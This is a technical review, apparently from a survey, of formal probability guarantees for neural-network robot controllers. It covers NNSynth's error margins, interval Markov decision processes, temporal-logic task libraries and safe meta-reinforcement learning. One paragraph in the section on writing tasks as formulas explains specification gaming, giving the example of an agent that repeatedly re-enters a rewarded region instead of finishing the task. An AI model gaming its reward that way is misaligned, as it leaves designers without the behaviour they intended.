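Here λ is the width of a cell, H the number of steps and A the volume of the state space. L is the Lipschitz constant of the transition density, so moving the current state by a distance d changes the probability density at any next state by at most L·d. If the computed average is at least p plus this margin, the true average is at least p. The logic is sound, but its practical value depends on the size of the margin, which the conference version doesn't report for any benchmark.

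For the robot, λ = 0.5, H = 16 and A = 400. The noise is normal with variance 0.75 in each coordinate. Within a cell the action is constant, so moving the robot simply shifts the bell curve of possible next positions, and L is the steepness of that curve. Along a straight line the steepest slope is 0.1486. The survey measures distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences, which makes a diagonal move count as shorter, so L is larger by a factor of √2, or 0.2102. The margin is

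0.5 × 16 × 400 × 0.2102 ≈ 673.

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this grid size. Taken literally, the loop's stopping test would never succeed, because no average can reach p + 673. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require cells about 0.0000074 wide, and covering the floor would take 7.2 trillion of them instead of 1,600. Even certifying a success probability just above zero from a computed 96% would take nearly 800 million cells.

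The heating benchmark is worse because its noise is tiny and, as Lavaei and colleagues point out in the survey, the bound grows without limit as the noise shrinks. If the noise variable is standard normal, each room's temperature varies randomly by about 0.01 degrees per step, and the formula gives a margin of more than three trillion. The computed 95% could itself be well off in either direction, because the cells are 0.4 degrees wide and treating a state as if it were at the centre can move it by 0.2 degrees, twenty times the typical noise. However, when Sun and Shoukry simulated the heating controller from 100 starting states, every run stayed within the safe range for the eight steps.

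### Tighter bounds

The table can still be good when the bound is useless, because the condition in Theorem 4.1 is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Suppose the robot's stored action aims at the middle of the goal. The robot then lands in the goal with probability 56.5% from the centre of the cell and 53.6% from the worst corner. The real error in this step is about three percentage points, but the formula allows for an error of 42, or 4,200 percentage points. The formula overestimates the error because it multiplies the steepest slope of the bell curve by the area of the whole floor, although the curve is almost flat over most of the floor.

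Comparing the two bell curves directly gives a better bound. The probability of landing in any given region differs by at most 0.162 between a start at the centre and a start at the corner. Over 16 steps, the errors add up to at most 2.6. This bound is still too loose to guarantee anything with the published grid, but a margin of 0.01 would need about 110 million cells, about 66,000 times fewer than the previous bound required.

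Researchers knew about the problem before NNSynth. *FAUST²* (2014) describes a tool of the same name that lets the user enter the largest acceptable error and estimates the running time before proceeding. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) calls better error bounds imperative for practical use and suggests computing the errors locally. The survey that NNSynth cites describes its own bound as "possibly, quite conservative" and recommends grids that are finer only where the error is large.

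Later work has mostly turned to interval Markov decision processes, which avoid a separate margin. For each cell and action, the program computes the lowest and highest probability of reaching each next cell, over all the states in the first cell. Dynamic programming with the least favourable probabilities within these limits then gives a lower bound on the true probability of success. A coarse grid makes this bound low, but never negative. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, used such intervals for systems whose dynamics model is itself a neural network. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, built a parallel tool for these processes that also covers tasks with no time limit, and applied it to a system with 14 state variables.

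*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) offers another option for linear systems. It bounds how far apart two trajectories can drift in one time step if they start in the same cell and are subject to the same noise, and accounts for that distance in the controller's design. NNSynth's loop could also work with intervals, because the network only determines which actions to examine.

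If a statistical answer is enough, simulation takes much less computation. The published figure shows eight runs. About 38,000 simulated runs from random starting states would estimate the robot's average probability of success to within one percentage point, with 99.9% confidence.

### Averages and costs

Theorem 4.1 concerns the probability of success averaged over starting states. An average of 90% could mean that the robot succeeds nine times in ten from everywhere, or that it always fails from a tenth of the floor and always succeeds from the rest. This difference matters for a safety requirement. Sun and Shoukry report only the averages, but the dynamic program computes a separate value for each cell, so an engineer could require every cell where the robot might start to meet the threshold.

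They also prove a separate result about cost, numbered Theorem 4.4 in the preprint and 4.2 in the conference version. It compares the tables from K rounds of the loop with the cheapest table that meets the specification. On average over the rounds, the excess cost is at most a constant times

1/(ηK) + (δI + λL_nn)/η + λL_nn + η,

where η is the learning rate and L_nn limits how quickly the network's output can change with the state. More rounds shrink the first term. The second comes from the local search and the grid, and it grows when η is small, so extra training cannot remove the excess altogether. There is a trade-off here with the earlier experiment: a wider search, with a larger δI, raised the probability of success, but it weakens this bound.

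The proof in the preprint *NNSynth* assumes that the cost is a convex function of the controller, meaning that the cost of a weighted average of two controllers is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. This is a strong assumption for a nonlinear robot. For example, steering left and steering right around an obstacle may have equally low costs, while the average of the two leads straight into it. The conference version states the theorem without mentioning convexity and refers readers to the preprint for the proof. It reports run times and probabilities of success for its experiments but no costs, so the experiments do not test this result.

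## A library of trained networks for tasks not known in advance

Weight projection and NNSynth both start from a known goal and a map of the obstacles. If an obstacle moves, an engineer has to repeat the analysis and perhaps the training. *Provably Safe Model-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Fatnassi and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper that covered only collision avoidance, proposed training a library of networks in advance and selecting from it once the task is known. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) extended the idea to tasks with several ordered stages and to robots whose exact dynamics are also unknown during training. It added an error bound, ways to reduce computing time, and tests on a robotic car. The journal version, published under the same title (Sun and Shoukry, 2024), reported further experiments and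 discussed the method's limits.

### Writing the task as a formula

Linear temporal logic adds operators about time to ordinary logic, so that a formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. ◇p means that p holds at some step, □p that it holds at every step, and p U q that q holds at some step and p at every step before it. The task of visiting region A, then B or C, and never touching D becomes

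◇(A ∧ ◇(B ∨ C)) ∧ □¬D.

The nesting specifies the order of the visits. The unnested formula ◇A ∧ ◇(B ∨ C) ∧ □¬D would also be true of a robot that visited B first and finished at A.

The method handles two restricted forms of the logic. Bounded formulas attach a time limit to each operator. Co-safe formulas are those that a trajectory can only satisfy by doing so within some finite number of steps. Avoiding D for ever fits neither form, so the engineer must set a time limit or require the robot to avoid D only until it finishes:

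¬D U (A ∧ (¬D U (B ∨ C))).

Standard software translates such a formula into a finite automaton, a small table of states that tracks progress. This one has four states, of which "done" and "failed" are final:

| Progress so far | Robot enters A | Robot enters B or C | Robot enters D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in A | Has visited A | No change | Failed |
| Has visited A | No change | Done | Failed |

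The automaton supplies the memory the task needs. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with A at the left end and B at the right. To visit A and then B, it has to move left from its starting point and later move right through the same point. A network whose only input is the robot's state outputs the same action both times. A planner that also tracks the automaton can use one network at that point before the visit to A and another afterwards.

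Sun and Shoukry chose to specify tasks in logic rather than rewards because an agent can score well on a reward without doing what its designer meant (specification gaming). If the designer gives a point for every entry into A, the agent may drive in and out of A without going on to B. Repeated visits to A don't help satisfy the formula. The individual networks still learn from a reward, but a badly chosen reward can't break the guarantee, because weight projection limits what each network can do.

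A formula can also be wrong. The version with "until" allows the robot to drive into D as soon as it has reached B. It also doesn't cover obstacles missing from the map, and a run that clears D by a millimetre satisfies it just as well as one that clears D by a metre. The proof covers only the formula as written, so someone still has to check that the formula describes the intended behaviour.

### Training before the task is known

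When the engineer knows the obstacles, each cell needs only one network, trained towards one safe controller set. Without a map, nobody can tell which controller set a cell will need. The method therefore trains a network for every pair of cell and controller set, using reinforcement learning on the nominal model with the reward

−w₁c(x, u) − w₂‖u − κ(x)‖.

Here c is a cost such as energy, κ is the affine function at the centre of the controller set P, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Weight projection then forces all the network's affine pieces on the cell into P.

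The planner can treat each trained network as a known symbol because the label (q, P) limits what the network can do anywhere in cell q. It can therefore plan with the labels alone, without examining the weights.

It is less clear why the method needs trained networks. The planner predicts the robot's motion as if the robot applied κ. An engineer could apply κ directly, which would avoid the training and remove one term from the error bound. A trained network can improve on κ by lowering the cost c, but Sun and Shoukry don't report costs for their experiments.

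### Selecting networks at run time

At run time, the engineer supplies the workspace, the formula, the starting states and a Gaussian process estimate of the model error. The program first builds a finite Markov decision process as NNSynth does, except that it chooses between controller sets instead of single actions and uses κ to represent each set. It then combines this model with the automaton, so that each state pairs a cell with a stage of progress. Finally, dynamic programming finds the controller set with the highest probability of completing the task. The resulting table lists one network for each cell, stage of progress and time step.

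In Sun and Shoukry's small example, six cells and two controller sets give twelve networks, and the same twelve serve three different tasks. The first task is to reach cell 6 within three steps while avoiding cell 4. The second is to reach cell 5 within four steps while avoiding cell 3. The third has the same target and the same cell to avoid as the second, but it allows only three steps and the robot moves differently.

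On one processor core, the selection took 32 seconds with 1,000 cells and 100 controller sets, and an hour with 4,096 cells and 900 controller sets. In the journal version, Sun and Shoukry concede that these computations "weaken the notion of 'generalization to unseen tasks.'"

### The correctness theorem

Theorem V.1 compares the computed probability of success with the true one. For every starting state,

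|true probability − computed probability| ≤ H·Z·Δ,

where H is the number of steps, Z is the number of automaton states, and Δ is the largest value over all cells of

Λη_q + BLη_q + √(m(n+1))·R·B·η_P.

Here η_q and η_P are the widths of the cells and the controller sets. Λ and B measure how much the distribution of the next state can change per unit change in the current state and in the action. L is an upper bound on how fast a network's output changes with the state, R is the largest size of a state, and n and m are the numbers of state variables and control inputs. The first two terms account for the robot being away from the centre of its cell, and the third accounts for the network using values of K and b away from the centre of its controller set.

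This theorem holds for each starting state, whereas NNSynth's holds only on average. Its bound is also tighter, because Λ adds up the local steepness of the bell curve. On NNSynth's robot benchmark, with the same grid and noise, the first term alone contributes about 12 for each automaton state. That is much smaller than NNSynth's margin of 673 but still too large to guarantee anything. The factor Z looks unnecessary, since the robot's next position already determines the automaton's next state. The 2022 paper doesn't give the bound's value for any experiment.

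Theorem V.2 compares the planner with the best possible controller of any form. Their probabilities of success differ by at most H·Z·(Δ + Δ*), where Δ* is an expression similar to Δ. Both bounds shrink towards zero as the grids become finer.

The theorems assume that the Gaussian process describes the model error correctly. Like NNSynth's, their bounds become useless when the noise is very small. The proof also treats each cell as lying entirely inside or outside each region in the formula, which is awkward when the engineer draws the grid before seeing the map. For a task like the one above, the engineer could enlarge the obstacles to whole cells and shrink the goals, but this would rule out some routes.

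### Reducing the cost

In the journal version's tests with 4,096 cells, training one network took 0.9 seconds on average. With 900 controller sets per cell, a complete library would contain 3.7 million networks and take about 39 days to train on one core.

Sun and Shoukry therefore train only the networks that a few sample tasks would select. If a new task needs a missing network, the program copies the trained network with the nearest cell and controller set, trains the copy briefly and projects its weights. This reuse of earlier training is called transfer learning. The guarantee still holds because it depends on the projection, not on how long the network trains. However, the projection can fail, and it might do so while the robot is already moving.

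The data-driven model reduces the number of transition probabilities to compute. As in NNSynth, a network trained on expert runs narrows the search, here to the controller sets whose actions are closest to the network's output. The timing tests above used 25 controller sets per cell. With this shortcut, Theorem V.1 still holds, but Theorem V.2 can fail because the program may skip the best controller set. Sun and Shoukry nevertheless write that their speed-ups preserve the theoretical guarantees. The shortcut also requires demonstrations of the new task, although the library is meant for tasks not known in advance.

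If the computed probability is too low from some starting cell, the program can halve the widths in both grids and try again. For the wheeled robot, each halving multiplies the number of cells by 8 and the number of controller sets by 16.

### Experiments

The simulation used 240 controller sets and a robot that drove at 0.3 metres per second and steered once a second. On a fixed task, the comparison with networks trained by imitation gave the same result as it did for weight projection.

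In a second study, Sun and Shoukry trained 658 small networks for one workspace in 39 minutes, then tested the planner in five others. A complete library would have needed 240 networks per cell, so 658 networks would not have been enough for three cells. All the runs they show reached the goal without a collision. One run of 35 steps needed 28 networks that were not in the library. Training them took 10.5 seconds, about 0.4 seconds each, which is fast enough for a robot that steers once a second. Since most of the networks in that run were new, it demonstrates fast retraining more than reuse of the library. The journal version adds three successful runs in a workspace with a very different obstacle layout.

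For the hardware test, Sun and Shoukry trained the networks on a simple bicycle model and used data from the PiCar only to estimate the model error. After the car's first lap, they removed part of an obstacle, and the planner found a better route. Selecting the networks again took 0.47 seconds.

The last study compared the planner with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a few trials. The four training workspaces differed only in the position of two obstacles along one axis. Three new workspaces required routes that could not be made by gradually bending a path from a training task without crossing an obstacle. PEARL drove safely in a training workspace after two trial runs there, but still collided in each of the new ones after 100. Sun and Shoukry's planner succeeded in that training workspace and all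 three new ones.

The comparison favours the planner because it received the new map and formula, while PEARL had to infer the task from its trials. The results show that explicit planning helps when the route has to change. A comparison with a conventional planner given the same map would have been a better test of what the trained networks contribute.

These tasks all consisted of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, so they barely tested the automaton's memory. The journal version adds tasks that patrol two to four goals. It describes them as visiting the goals "infinitely often", but the method handles only finite tasks, so Sun and Shoukry lengthened the time limit until the program found a solution. In a separate test with random disturbances and 50 starting states, finer grids raised the success rate.

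Sun and Shoukry also tested systems with up to ten state variables. Building the model and selecting the networks took 34 minutes for ten variables, but judging by the number of cells, each variable was divided into only three intervals, compared with 18 for the two-variable system.

### Safety guarantees in meta-reinforcement learning

Sun and Shoukry's 2022 statement that meta-reinforcement learning lacked formal safety guarantees was too broad, because *Safe Model-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already described a framework for probabilistically safe operation with uncertain dynamics. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later bounded constraint violations averaged over tasks, which still allows a bad result on any one task.

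In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), Xu and Zhu prove "anytime safety", meaning that every policy the agent uses while adapting to a new task satisfies the safety constraint. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), Ni and Kamgarpour point out that this result assumes the new task is known, as Sun and Shoukry's does.

In this line of work, the constraint usually concerns an expected total. Each step receives a safety score, later steps count for less, and the average total over runs must not be negative. Suppose a safe step scores 0.01, a collision scores −1, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. A run without collisions totals 1. A collision at the second step lowers the total by 0.9999, which leaves it positive, so a policy that collided once in every run could count as safe. Harsher scores would reduce this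 problem but not remove it, because the proofs assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin on every task, and any such margin allows occasional collisions.

Sun and Shoukry instead bound the probability that a run satisfies the whole formula, including reaching the goal. This probability is closer to what a robot's operator wants to know, but bounding it requires a model of the dynamics and a grid fine enough for the bound to be useful.

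More recent methods drop the assumption that the new task is known. Ni and Kamgarpour start with a cautious policy that satisfies the constraint on every task in the family, then gradually mix in more rewarding ones. They prove that, with high probability, every policy along the way satisfies the constraint. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) trains an agent to estimate the probability of avoiding unsafe regions indefinitely, given the robot's state and the agent's current beliefs about the task. The agent uses this estimate to filter out dangerous actions. Like Sun and Shoukry's probability, the estimate describes whole runs, but it is learned and has no proven error bound.
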